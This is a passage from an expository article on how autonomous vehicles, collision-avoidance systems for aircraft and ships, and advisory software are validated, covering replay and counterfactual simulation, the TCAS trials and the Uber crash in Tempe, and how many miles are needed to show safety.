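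*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published results for driving methods in open-loop and closed-loop tests. Across seven methods, the rank correlation between path error and closed-loop score was −0.36, where −1 would mean that a smaller error always went with better driving. UniAD had the smallest error and the second-worst driving score. With only seven methods, a correlation of this size could easily be due to chance.

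NAVSIM's score tracked the closed-loop score much better, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight methods. The main exception was SafeDrive, which ranked third on NAVSIM but fifth in closed loop. It had the best scores for avoiding collisions and staying on the road, but made less progress than the leaders, and the closed-loop test penalised slow driving. The researchers suggest that such weaknesses compound over time. A slightly slow car loses little in four seconds, but over several minutes it may miss a green light, wait through the red and run out of time.

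The 0.90 figure is encouraging but fragile. The eight methods used different sensors and neural networks, and repeated runs of the same method could differ by about five points out of 100. The result also does not carry over well to the newer simulators. *Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), from the same university group as *LaWanle*, reports that DrivoR scored 93.7 on NAVSIM but only 0.349 out of 1 in AlpaSim. The paper's own model scored 88.5 on NAVSIM and 0.907 in AlpaSim. Training in AlpaSim gave that model an advantage there, but DrivoR still drove much worse in that simulator despite its higher open-loop score.

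Comparing versions of one design removes some of these differences. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), a report from Waymo, found that closed-loop failures fell along a regular curve as the company trained a family of models with more computing power. Open-loop results followed a similar curve, and the report concludes that they can be a good proxy for closed-loop results. *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) found less agreement between the two as researchers added training data, and closed-loop driving did not improve indefinitely. The findings may differ because the studies used different models or simulators, or because one varied computing power and the other varied data.

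*iPad* (2025) tested 20 saved versions of its model from different stages of training. Versions that made more progress in open-loop tests also drove better in closed loop, but versions with better open-loop collision scores drove worse. The paper suggests this happened because the replayed traffic, unlike real drivers, doesn't react to the vehicle being tested.

In *DriveE2E* (2025), the model with the largest open-loop path error also drove worst, but the model with the smallest error did not drive best. A developer can therefore reasonably use a shadow log to reject a new version that is much worse than the old one. A good result justifies moving on to closed-loop tests, and a drop in replayed collisions should be given little weight until someone has checked how the other drivers would have reacted.

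### Stopping the replay early

The simplest remedy is to stop the replay before the virtual car moves far from the real one. If engineers accept a gap of one metre and the software brakes 3 metres per second squared harder than the human, they have to stop the replay after 0.8 seconds. If it brakes only 0.5 metres per second squared harder, they can continue for two seconds. The lifetime setting in the Darmstadt method applies the same idea with a fixed limit.

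This assumes that nobody nearby would have reacted within that time. That is reasonable for a driver who needs about a second to notice brake lights, but less so for one already watching for a signal to go first.

Ending a replay early also hides the outcome. A car travelling at 20 metres per second takes 6.7 seconds to stop at 3 metres per second squared, so a one-second replay contains only the start of the manoeuvre. Engineers can calculate how hard the car would then have to brake or swerve, and so whether it could still avoid a collision, but not whether the software would have avoided it.

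### Simulating the reactions

A longer test needs simulated road users who respond to the vehicle being tested. The nuPlan benchmark has two versions, which are scored separately. According to *Mosaic* (2026), other vehicles repeat their recorded paths in one and respond through the intelligent driver model (IDM) in the other.

IDM calculates a following car's acceleration as a[1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s\*/s)²]. Here v is the car's speed, v₀ is the speed its driver wants, and a is its acceleration from rest on an empty road. s is the actual gap to the car ahead, and s\* is the gap the driver wants. When both cars travel at the same speed, s\* is a minimum gap plus the distance the follower covers in a chosen following time.

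The model introduces a new error when applied to the follower in the first example. With a desired speed of 25 metres per second, an acceleration of 1.5 metres per second squared, a minimum gap of 2 metres and a following time of one second, the simulated driver wants a gap of 22 metres but has only 12. It therefore brakes at about 4.2 metres per second squared before the car in front has done anything, whereas the recorded driver was happy to stay close. Engineers can shorten the following time to match, but they still have to guess how quickly this particular driver would react to brake lights. IDM also models only car-following, so the simulated driver never swerves or changes lane to get past the car ahead.

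Models that learn from recorded traffic can imitate a wider range of behaviour. Waymo used such simulated drivers alongside replayed ones in its 2025 report. But a simulated driver that learned by imitation can make compounding errors too, so its behaviour may become less realistic the longer the test runs.

*Bridging the Gap between Open Loop Tests and Statistical Validation* (Koenig, Gutbrod and colleagues, 2017) proposes using the recording to make the simulated drivers more realistic. The method is for software that runs silently in customers' cars. A program first combines the sensor data into a model of the scene, using later measurements to fill in earlier moments. It then uses later parts of the recording to infer what each surrounding driver intended. Next, it runs a simulation from the real scene onward, with the other drivers pursuing those intentions but reacting to the software's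 actions. Finally, it checks the result for errors and adds up the distance the software would have driven safely.

For example, if a recorded car moves into the left lane four seconds later, the program can infer that its driver already wanted to change lanes. In the simulation, that driver still tries to move left but waits if the virtual car is in the way, whereas plain replay would put both cars in the same place.

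The method assumes that other drivers' intentions did not depend on what the human in the test car did, but often they did. Another driver may have changed lane because the test car was slow, and would have stayed behind it if the software had been driving. The paper presents results for recognising intentions and assessing danger, but the safe distance that the complete method produces would need its own check against cars that the software really drives.

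### Reweighting the log

Statisticians can evaluate the software without simulating other people. They look for logged moments when the human did what the software would have done, and use the real outcomes. This is called off-policy evaluation because it judges one decision rule, or policy, with data collected under another.

Suppose a log contains 1,000 approaches to a traffic light that has just turned amber. The human braked in 200 of them and drove on in 800, while the software would always brake. The method ignores the 800 and gives each of the 200 a weight of 5, which is the software's probability of braking (1) divided by the human's (0.2). If the car behind hit the braking car in two of the 200 cases, the software's estimated collision rate is 2 × 5 / 1,000, or 1%, based entirely on how the drivers behind really reacted.

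But the human driver may have checked the mirror and braked only when nobody was close behind. The software would also brake in front of tailgaters, so 1% would be too low. If the log includes the distance to the car behind, engineers can calculate separate weights for near and distant followers. They can't correct for something the driver noticed but the sensors didn't, or for actions the driver never took. If nobody braked with a lorry close behind, for example, the log contains no outcome to reweight.

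For a series of decisions, the method multiplies the ratios for each decision, and the usable data quickly run out. If the software and the human agree with probability 0.9 at each decision, independently, they agree on all 50 decisions in a log with probability 0.9⁵⁰, so only about 52 of 10,000 logs still match. At ten decisions per second, 50 decisions cover five seconds of driving.

If the software agreed with the human on 99% of decisions, about 61% of the logs would match, but the software would hardly differ from the human. Disagreements also tend to cluster in difficult situations, so the matching logs are mostly the easy ones. Reweighting therefore works best for single decisions with a quick result, such as whether to brake at an amber light, and is nearly useless for judging how software would handle a whole junction.

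### If the safety driver had not taken over

The same question arises when the software is actually driving and a human takes over. The human may have prevented a collision or interfered for no reason, and either way the recording from then on contains the human's driving. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, faced this question with 6.1 million miles of supervised driving around Phoenix in 2019. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes how the company simulated what would have happened without each takeover.

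The simulation starts with the car's position and motion just before the takeover. It runs the software version that was in the car at the time, gives it the recorded sensor data, and calculates where the car would have gone. A program then checks whether the simulated car overlaps with the recorded position of another road user. If it does, a model of human collision avoidance replaces that road user's recorded movement. The simulated road user reacts after a delay and brakes or swerves within human limits. Waymo calibrated the model on real collisions and near misses.

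Their example resembles the false collision described earlier. A Waymo car slows for a pedestrian who isn't going to cross, and the safety driver takes over and speeds up again. In the simulation the car keeps slowing, and the recorded car behind runs into it. When the collision avoidance model is added, the following driver brakes too.

When Waymo simulated what would have happened without each takeover, more than 99.9% of cases had no contact and 27 had one. Its cars also had 20 actual contacts, including one during a further 65,000 miles without a safety driver. Two of the actual contacts happened after a takeover and would have been more severe without it, so Waymo counted their simulated versions instead. This gives the published totals of 18 actual and 29 simulated contacts.

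A count of actual collisions would have left out five of the eight most serious events, those with an actual or expected airbag deployment, because they happened only in simulation. It would also have left out four other cases in which a driver tried to pass on the right while the Waymo car was slowing for a right turn with its indicator on. The safety driver took over each time, but in the simulation the Waymo car turned into the other vehicle.

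Waymo's method has two advantages over shadow mode. The software had been driving until the takeover, so the simulation's starting position already included any error that had built up. The simulation also had to cover only a few seconds.

Waymo's simulations still depended on assumptions about how people would react. In one case, a car was coming the wrong way down the road late at night. Waymo assumed that its driver was badly impaired or tired and would not react, so in the simulation that car hit the stationary Waymo vehicle at 29 miles per hour, though an alert driver might have stopped. In other cases the model produced a single response, although real reaction times vary. If the modelled driver just manages to stop, a slower one would have crashed, but the published count gives that possibility no weight.

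The screening step could also miss collisions. Waymo used the model of human reactions only when the simulated car overlapped with somebody's recorded position. Suppose a safety driver takes over and brakes sharply, and a driver on a side road sees this and waits. If the safety driver had not taken over, the other driver might have pulled out in front of the Waymo car. But the recording shows the other driver staying on the side road, so there is no overlap and Waymo would not use the model. Schwall and colleagues describe the simulations as "informative, but not definitive".

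Waymo (2020) named these takeover simulations and large-scale replay of recorded drives as ways to measure the software's overall performance before release. In 2021 the company published simulations of its software in reconstructed fatal crashes from its Arizona service area. These simulations also relied on assumptions about the other drivers. Waymo has since published crash counts from many millions of driverless miles, where no safety driver can take over and the outcomes are real.

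### Looking for unnecessary takeovers

*VP-AutoTest* (Cui, Fang and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar simulation for almost the opposite purpose, to find takeovers that weren't needed. The paper cites statistics that drivers start 77% of takeovers on their own initiative rather than because the system has failed. Its test platform combines real cars on a test site with simulated traffic. When a safety driver takes over, the platform copies the scene into a traffic simulator, where the driving software continues while the human drives the real car. The paper calls this parallel deduction.

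In one case the paper describes, an autonomous car was turning left at a T-junction as another car approached from the opposite direction. The safety driver took over and gave way, and the other car passed at 19 kilometres per hour. In the simulation, the software braked less and went first, and the oncoming car slowed to let it through. The paper concludes that the takeover was inappropriate.

That conclusion depends entirely on the simulated driver's decision to yield. The safety driver gave way and the real driver passed first, so the recording does not show how the real driver would have reacted to a car turning across the road. In another test in the same paper, a vehicle programmed to be aggressive sped up from 9 to 12 kilometres per hour at a junction to claim the right of way, but the car under test, running different driving software, did not slow down as expected.

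In accuracy checks, the platform's trajectories correlated closely with those from road tests, at 0.989 for unprotected left turns. But a simulation can reproduce the usual shape of a left turn very well and still be wrong about how often an oncoming driver yields.

A simulated driver who yields too readily makes the software look better than it is in both systems. Waymo would count too few collisions, and VP-AutoTest would label too many takeovers unnecessary. The second mistake may be worse if safety drivers learn from it to wait longer before taking over. A better test would run the left turn many times with different oncoming drivers. If the car collided in ten of 100 runs, the takeover was justified, even though the most likely outcome was harmless.

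### When the missing reaction matters

The open-loop problem is mild when the software's output would hardly have affected anyone else. Pedestrian detection is the clearest case, because the program's report doesn't change whether a pedestrian is there. Even then, a silent test covers only what is visible from the route the human took. Short warnings, like the emergency-braking orders that Tesla tested silently, are also fairly easy to judge, because a false alarm usually becomes clear within seconds.

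The problem is severe when drivers negotiate. A merging car edges towards a gap, the driver behind slows down or closes it, and the merging car responds. Each action depends on the last, so one different action at the start can make the rest of the recording useless. The same happens at a junction where neither driver clearly has priority. The software's skill in these situations lies mostly in how it influences other people and responds to them, which replay leaves out.

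For ships, the accuracy of a replay can depend on what the software does. In open water, the ferry should give way while the cargo ship holds its course and speed. If the software turns the ferry early and clearly, a replayed cargo ship that sails straight on is a fair approximation of a real one. If the software does nothing, the replay becomes wrong just as the encounter becomes dangerous, because a real cargo ship would be expected to take avoiding action.

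When the ships are close together, engineers can't make the test valid by shortening the replay, because the ferry needs several minutes to pass behind the cargo ship. At 10 metres per second, a ferry that has turned 30 degrees moves 300 metres sideways every minute. The cargo ship's officers may notice this within the first minute, and could change course, slow down or call the ferry by radio. In a narrow channel, the water moving between the two hulls can also push or pull both ships, so the cargo ship's recorded track would be wrong even if nobody on its bridge touched the controls.

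## Advisory mode: when a person carries out the command

If the ferry's software runs in advisory mode and the master accepts the proposed 30-degree turn, the ferry turns and the officers on the cargo ship respond. Engineers no longer have to guess how the cargo ship would have reacted. But the software's commands take effect only when the master carries them out, so the trial measures the master and the software together.

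Suppose the advice is right in 90 of 100 encounters, and the master alone would be right in 95. A master who follows all the advice gets 90 right, one who ignores it gets 95, and one who follows the good advice and corrects 8 of the 10 errors gets 98. These results differ even though the software is the same, so a good result with one crew may not carry over to another.

### TCAS with its displays hidden

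Engineers tested the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) on airliners first with its advice hidden from the pilots and later with it visible. TCAS sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft and uses the replies to calculate the time to collision. For two airliners five nautical miles apart and closing at 600 knots, this is 30 seconds. TCAS issues a traffic advisory to show the pilots where to look. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory to climb, descend or limit vertical speed, and the pilots fly the manoeuvre themselves.

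In 1981, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) chose TCAS for development. Piedmont Airlines carried a prototype on scheduled flights of two Boeing 727s from November 1981 to March 1982, according to *TCAS Development and the Federal Role*, a 1989 report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. The pilots could not see the displays, which observers watched from the cockpit's spare seat.

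The FAA's *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) Symposium (3rd)* (1982) reports that in 928 hours the system issued only 25 resolution advisories against airborne aircraft, about one every 37 hours. Traffic advisories came about once every five hours, and some observers watched all day without seeing anything. A high percentage of the alerts were unwanted, and officials made it a priority to suppress those caused by aircraft on the ground.

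The officials also realised that crews would sometimes have good reason to disregard an advisory, for example if they could already see the other aircraft and had agreed with the controller to keep clear of it. The FAA therefore dropped a planned feature in which TCAS would send a message to simpler units in other aircraft, indicating whether it would pass above or below them. The message would have misled the other pilot if the TCAS pilot then did the opposite.

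The hidden trial could measure how often alerts occurred and whether they made sense, but not how pilots would respond. In test flights by MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, a second aircraft made planned approaches towards a small Cessna whose pilots had not been told about them. When the traffic display showed an aircraft coming towards them at nearly the same height, the pilots tended to climb or descend by about 200 feet before TCAS issued any resolution advisory. All the height changes observed by October 1982 had increased the separation. The FAA's *TCAS Operational Evaluation Project Plan* (1983) then provided for up to 12 pilots, half of them with previous TCAS experience, to face unannounced encounters in a Boeing 727 while an observer recorded their performance and opinions.

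### TCAS with its displays visible

Piedmont's second trial ran from March 1987 to January 1988 on a single Boeing 727 and covered about 1,200 hours. The crew could now see the displays, but could act on them only in visual flight conditions, when they could also look for the other aircraft. The FAA had planned this restriction in 1982 because it did not know how often TCAS might give a wrong command. According to *TCAS Development and the Federal Role*, pilots particularly valued the help in spotting traffic, and TCAS had no noticeable effect on air traffic control or the pilots' workload. The alert rate was higher than expected.

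United then flew equipment certified for the full range of airline operations for over 2,000 hours, and Northwest did the same for about 2,500. United concluded that TCAS substantially improved safety, but asked for changes to prevent disruptive and unnecessary advisories. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that "the human dimension escapes prediction" and recommended equipping 15% to 30% of the commercial fleet early, so that problems would be found before every airline had installed the system.

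Wider use of TCAS revealed problems. According to a 2011 FAA booklet, early studies of radar data had found that 90% of advisories required a height change of less than 300 feet. When the FAA evaluated TCAS in widespread service, the actual change was often much greater, which disrupted controllers' work. The evaluation also found several conflicts with existing air traffic control procedures (Flight Safety Foundation, 1992). The next major version of TCAS was designed to issue fewer advisories and keep height changes smaller.

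The wording also misled some pilots. "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" was meant to make them climb or descend more slowly, but they did so faster. The next version replaced it with "Level off, level off". In a hidden trial, engineers would have counted the original advisory as correct, because the calculation behind it was sound.

Pilots could also receive conflicting instructions. In July 2002, a controller told the crew of a Russian airliner over Überlingen, Germany, to descend while their TCAS issued a command to climb. They followed the controller. The crew of a cargo aircraft followed their TCAS command to descend, and the two aircraft collided, killing 71 people.

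*The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) reports that only 13% of pilots' responses in the airspace around Boston were as prompt and strong as the TCAS calculations assume. In 63%, pilots manoeuvred in the advised direction but more slowly or gently, and in 24% they went the opposite way. Some of those pilots had probably seen the other aircraft and judged it safe to disregard the advice. Even so, a safety estimate that assumes the ideal response applies to only a minority of these encounters.

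### ACAS X

Engineers wrote the TCAS logic as a long set of rules. For its successor, ACAS X, they built a probability model of how encounters develop and assigned penalties to collisions, alerts and reversals of earlier advice. A computer then works backwards from the possible outcomes to find the advice with the lowest expected penalty in each situation, and stores the results in a table for use in flight. If the penalty were 10,000 points for a collision and one point for an alert, an alert would be worthwhile whenever it reduced the chance of collision by more than one in 10,000.

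This approach lets designers include an imperfect pilot in the calculation. In *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models* (2011), Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer treated the pilot's delay as random instead of assuming a fixed reaction time. This makes the system less likely to choose advice that works only if the pilot reacts at once. The accuracy of the calculation still depends on how well the probabilities match the responses of real crews.

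The FAA flew a prototype in staged encounters in 2013, and the standards body RTCA published the first ACAS X standard for airliners in 2018. Much of the evaluation relied on simulated encounters and on data from TCAS in service. The FAA's 2011 booklet describes a programme to collect resolution advisories and radar tracks from monitoring stations at twenty US sites, partly to develop requirements for the next system. These data cover far more flying than Piedmont could, but the pilots had already seen TCAS advice, so a recorded track may include the manoeuvre it prompted. To test ACAS X fairly on such an encounter, analysts first have to estimate how the aircraft would have flown without TCAS.

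In ACAS Xu, the version for drones, the aircraft can carry out the advice automatically. NASA flew a prototype on its Ikhana drone in 2014. When the response is automatic, testers don't have to model a pilot's delay, but nobody is there to reject a wrong command.

### The *Bastø VI*

The Norwegian ferry *Bastø VI*, which carries cars and passengers across the Oslofjord between Horten and Moss, had automatic steering before it began trials of advice on avoiding other ships. Riviera, a shipping publication, reports that in February 2020 the ferry left the quay, crossed the fjord and docked automatically in normal service with a full load. Kongsberg, a Norwegian technology company, supplied the system. A six-month trial followed, with the captain in charge and a full bridge crew.

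This was supervised operation rather than advisory mode. The system could follow a planned crossing but could not handle an encounter with another ship. If it detected something on a collision course, an alarm sounded and the captain took over. The operator, Bastø Fosen, required crews to make regular manual crossings to keep up their skills. In trials the previous December, the ferry had consistently arrived within two seconds of the scheduled time. That is good evidence that the system controlled speed and position accurately, but it doesn't show how well the system would handle traffic.

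The SIMAROS project (Safe Implementation of Autonomous and Remotely Operated functions on Ships) worked on this harder problem. DNV's *SIMAROS* describes a system the project demonstrated on the ferry, which combined cameras, radar and AIS into a single picture of the surroundings for the navigators. DNV's task was to develop a way to assure such systems, because it thought existing methods could not handle their complexity.

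A second project, SAFEMATE, developed the advice further. DNV's *SAFEMATE showing the way for autonomous shipping* describes how machine learning detects and classifies objects around the ship. A separate, deterministic program calculates a suggested route under the collision regulations, so the same input always gives the same suggestion.

One difficulty was combining the sensors. If the radar and a camera place the same ship in slightly different positions, the system may treat it as two ships and plan a route around both. The navigators also needed to understand why the system suggested a particular route. Without a reason, a navigator can only compare the suggestion with their own plan, and cannot tell whether the system has detected something they missed.

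The project tested the system in bridge simulators at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, where researchers could change a ship's speed or position and see how the advice changed. On the ferry, Kongsberg logged hundreds of gigabytes of time-stamped data a day and compared them with what the navigator did. This comparison is harder to interpret when the navigator has seen the advice, because a navigator whose route matches it may have chosen that route independently or followed the display.

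DNV's *Autonomy for maritime safety*, a summary of the project, says the resulting system notifies navigators of uncharted obstacles that pose a collision risk, and that the work contributed to DNV's rules for autonomous and remotely operated ships. DNV's accounts give no figures for how often the advice was right, how often navigators followed it or how many false warnings they received. The hidden Piedmont trial, by contrast, produced a count of advisories and the hours flown, so outsiders could work out a rate. The *Bastø VI* trials show that such a system can run on a working ferry, but there is little public evidence yet that it makes the crossing safer.

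### Following wrong advice

People sometimes follow advice that their instruments contradict, which is called automation bias. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) measured this in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* Students performed a simplified flying task and watched a set of gauges. Some had a computer aid that told them when to respond. The researchers had warned these students that the aid could make mistakes but the gauges were always correct.

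Students with the aid and students without it had the same gauges, so their results can be compared directly. When the aid failed to report an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges showed to be wrong, students followed the recommendation about 65% of the time. They were not professional pilots, and a mistake endangered nobody, so the percentages may not apply to a ship's bridge.

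Advisory mode therefore gives less protection than it seems to. Suppose the ferry's software gives wrong advice once in 100 encounters. If the master follows 65% of that wrong advice, the ferry makes a wrong turn about once in 150 encounters, compared with none if the master rejects every error.

A second source of information can help a person catch a wrong command. On 9 July 1982, TCAS issued a climb command to a Lincoln Laboratory test pilot because the transponder on another aircraft, which had faulty altitude equipment, reported it as 100 feet below him. The pilot could see that it was actually about 200 feet above, so he kept his height and stayed clear, but in cloud he would have had no way to check.

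### Ignoring advice after false alarms

False alarms can have the opposite effect. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) interrupted people's work on a task with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were genuine, depending on the group. About 90% of participants roughly matched their response rate to the share of genuine alarms, so when 25% were genuine, they responded to about 25% of all alarms.

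This strategy works badly if a person can't tell which alarms are genuine. If 25 out of 100 alarms are genuine, someone who responds to 25 at random will catch only about six of the genuine ones and miss about 19. On a real bridge, the officer can look at the radar before deciding, and should do better.

Evidence from working controllers is more encouraging. In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, Wickens and colleagues (2009) studied 495 alerts that warned US controllers about aircraft getting too close. Of these alerts, 45% were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that these controllers ignored genuine alerts or responded to them more slowly. Controllers had often acted before the alert. Unlike the laboratory participants, they could see the traffic for themselves.

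A low response rate doesn't necessarily mean that people distrust the system. According to the FAA's booklet, most cases of "no response" to TCAS happen because pilots can see the other aircraft or are making parallel approaches in good visibility. But a pilot who sees an aircraft may be looking at the wrong one. A crew that doesn't respond is in effect taking responsibility for keeping the aircraft apart, according to US guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation.

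Early false alarms can distort a trial's later results. If the first version of the ferry's software gives many useless warnings, the crew may go on ignoring warnings from an improved version. A low acceptance rate for the new version would then be partly due to the old version's faults.

### When a followed warning removes the evidence

Even a perfect response to a warning can hide whether the warning was needed. Say the ferry's software gives 100 warnings, and 20 of those encounters would have ended in a dangerously close pass without them. The master follows 90 warnings, including 18 of the 20 that matter, and each turn succeeds. The warnings have prevented 18 close passes, but that number does not appear in the log, which contains only the two that happened. From the same log, a sceptic might conclude that 98 warnings were false, and the supplier might claim to have prevented 90 incidents.

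The ten ignored warnings give some evidence of the danger, because they show what happened when the master did not follow the advice. Two of them ended in a close pass, which matches the true rate of 20%. But masters are more likely to ignore a warning when they can see that the other ship will pass clear, so the rate among ignored warnings will usually be lower than the true rate.

An early warning can prevent a later one. In a Lincoln Laboratory test on 19 August 1982, a traffic advisory helped a pilot in a holding pattern spot an approaching aircraft. He delayed his turn with the controller's approval, and no resolution advisory was necessary. A count of resolution advisories would not include this encounter, although the traffic display probably helped to resolve it.

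The loss of evidence also matters if engineers use the log to retrain the software. Vaid and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings*, simulated this problem with records of about 130,000 intensive-care admissions. In the simulation, doctors acted on a program's warnings and prevented some patients from deteriorating. When the researchers retrained the program on the altered records, its specificity (the share of safe patients for whom it correctly gave no warning) fell by between 9% and 39%. The program had learned from patients who looked ill but recovered, and the retraining did not account for the warnings that had helped them. A log of avoided collisions has the same flaw, and would teach navigation software that a ship on a collision course usually passes safely.

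To estimate the benefit of TCAS, analysts have to reconstruct encounters and calculate what would have happened without it. The FAA cites studies in which near mid-air collisions with TCAS, including a few that TCAS itself caused, numbered less than a tenth of those without it. These estimates resemble those Waymo made for its takeovers, and they depend on assumptions about how pilots respond.

### The crash in Tempe

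Pilots using TCAS received advice and had time to judge it. On the evening of 18 March 2018, the operator of an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, had the authority to intervene but received no warning until the last moment. The car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road.

Uber had designed its software to hold off hard braking for one second after detecting an emergency, because a false detection could otherwise make the car brake violently. During this delay, which Uber called action suppression, the software checked the hazard and the operator had a chance to take over. The software gave no alert when the delay began. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving.

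The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) reconstructed the last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

| Seconds before impact | Speed, mph | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | The radar detected Herzberg. The software classed her as a vehicle outside the car's path. |
| 5.2 | 45 | The lidar, a laser scanner, detected her. The software classed her as an unknown, stationary object. |
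| 4.2 to 2.7 | 45 | The classification changed repeatedly between vehicle and unknown object. The software predicted that she would stay still or move along the next lane. |
| 2.6 | 45 | The software classed her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path. |
| 1.5 | 44 | It classed her as unknown again, now partly in the car's path, and planned to steer around her. |
| 1.2 | 43 | It classed her as a bicycle fully in the car's path. Steering around her was no longer possible, and action suppression began. |
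| 0.2 | 41 | Suppression ended. The software began a gradual slowdown and sounded an alert. |
| 0.02 | 39 | The operator took hold of the steering wheel, which disengaged the software. |
| 0.7 after impact | 37 | The operator braked. |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the data on Herzberg's earlier movement, so it could not determine that she was steadily crossing the road. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians crossing away from a marked crossing. Because of these faults, the software detected the danger more than four seconds late.

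The car was about 22 metres from her when suppression began. If the brakes had immediately produced a steady deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, the car would still have hit her, but at about 18 miles per hour instead of 39. Braking force takes time to build up, so the actual benefit would have been smaller. Removing the one-second wait would have reduced the impact speed, but avoiding the collision required an earlier reaction.

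Uber relied on the operator for that reaction. The investigators found that she had been looking down for most of the last six seconds and looked up only about one second before the impact. Her phone had been streaming a television programme. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. Three seconds before impact, the car was about 58 metres away, and firm braking could have stopped it in about 28 metres.

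Uber relied on the operator to watch the road and recognise an emergency without an alert, which she failed to do. Uber had weakened this safeguard by reducing the crew from two people to one some months earlier and by rarely checking the recordings from the camera that faced the operator. The investigators gave her inattention as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor supervision of operators and its failure to guard against complacency as contributing factors.

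Volvo later simulated how its disabled system would have responded to 20 variations in the pedestrian's movement. The simulated car avoided the collision in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. These are the manufacturer's estimates, but they suggest that Uber had switched off a second safeguard that didn't depend on the operator's attention.

### Recording advice and testing without it

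Engineers need separate records of the advice and the action to learn from an advisory trial. For the ferry, these would include when the software calculated the turn, when the display showed it, and when the master moved the wheel. If the master began turning two seconds before the advice appeared, engineers shouldn't attribute the turn to the software. The recorder needs its own connection to the rudder sensor, because a log made by the advisory software may leave out the moments when that software failed.

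Even with time stamps, researchers can't tell what prompted the master to act. In tests that Lincoln Laboratory presented in 1982, controllers told pilots about traffic an average of about 15 seconds before TCAS did, so a pilot who manoeuvred after the TCAS alert might have been responding to the controller. Researchers can ask navigators to enter their plan before they see the advice, and then record whether they change it. This separates the navigator's judgement from the system's well in a simulator, but on a real ship it adds work when the bridge may already be busy.

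Control periods with hidden advice give a stronger comparison. The software runs on every crossing but shows the master its suggestions only on crossings chosen at random. If close passes are less common on those crossings, the only likely explanations are the advice and chance. The first Piedmont trial and the air traffic shadow-mode trials also withheld their commands from the people flying, but neither design by itself includes a randomised comparison with visible advice.

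For rare events, the ferry would need a long trial. Suppose one crossing in 500 involves a close pass when the advice is hidden, and visible advice halves that rate. Engineers would need about 23,500 crossings with the advice hidden and another 23,500 with it visible for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level. At 20 crossings a day, that would take more than six years. They can instead measure more frequent behaviour, such as how early the master turns, but an earlier turn isn't always safer.

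Comparisons with the control periods can also be misleading. A master who has come to rely on the display may keep a poorer lookout when it is blank, which would make the advice seem more beneficial than it is. The benefit would be understated if the master has learned from the display where danger usually appears and does better even without it. Engineers can also hardly justify hiding a warning of an imminent collision. They can let urgent warnings through during control periods, but the comparison then no longer covers the most dangerous encounters.

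Engineers also need to measure how long a person takes to resume control. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) found that unsafe human actions on autonomous ships are concentrated in handovers and emergencies. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017), 26 drivers in a car simulator could choose when to resume control after a request, and they took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. If a design gives every driver the same warning time, the slow drivers matter more than the average. People may react faster in an emergency, but a driver who touches the wheel quickly may not yet understand the situation.

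Porathe, in *Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships* (2021), proposes a display for operators on shore that opens with an alarm, shows the software's plan and counts down to when a decision is due. The software carries on with its plan unless the operator overrules it, and never requires a split-second decision. He had not tested the display with operators, and he acknowledges that it will not open if the software fails to detect the problem. In Tempe, the software detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. An alert at that moment would have reached the operator about a fifth of a second before she looked up on her own.

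## How much evidence silent running can give

A developer can run a silent trial for millions of kilometres. To judge how much evidence that distance gives, it helps to first work out how far a car that actually drives itself would have to go without a death to match human drivers.

### The rule of three

Suppose the chance of a fatal crash is p in every mile, regardless of what happened in earlier miles. The chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−pn) when p is small. Because a dangerous car might still have a clean record by luck, statisticians look for the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance. Setting e^(−pn) = 0.05 gives pn = 2.996, so after n miles with no event, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. Medical researchers also use it. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a seizure,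 the bound on the seizure rate is one in 1,000.

American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), published by the research organisation RAND, calculates that autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. This distance is 2.996, the factor for 95% confidence with no deaths, divided by the 2013 rate. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover it. A single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

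Even then, the fleet would only have shown that it was probably no worse than human drivers. If its death rate were actually 20% lower, it would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing this. More common events require far less driving. Reported injuries happen 77 times per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that the fleet's injury rate was probably no worse than that of human drivers.

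Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, applied the same factor of three to New York's taxis, which had one critical crash per 134 million miles in 2015. They calculated that about 400 million miles of testing would be needed. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025. Even with no deaths over that distance, the upper bound on the death rate would be about 1.8 per 100 million miles.

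### Why shadow miles do not fit the sum

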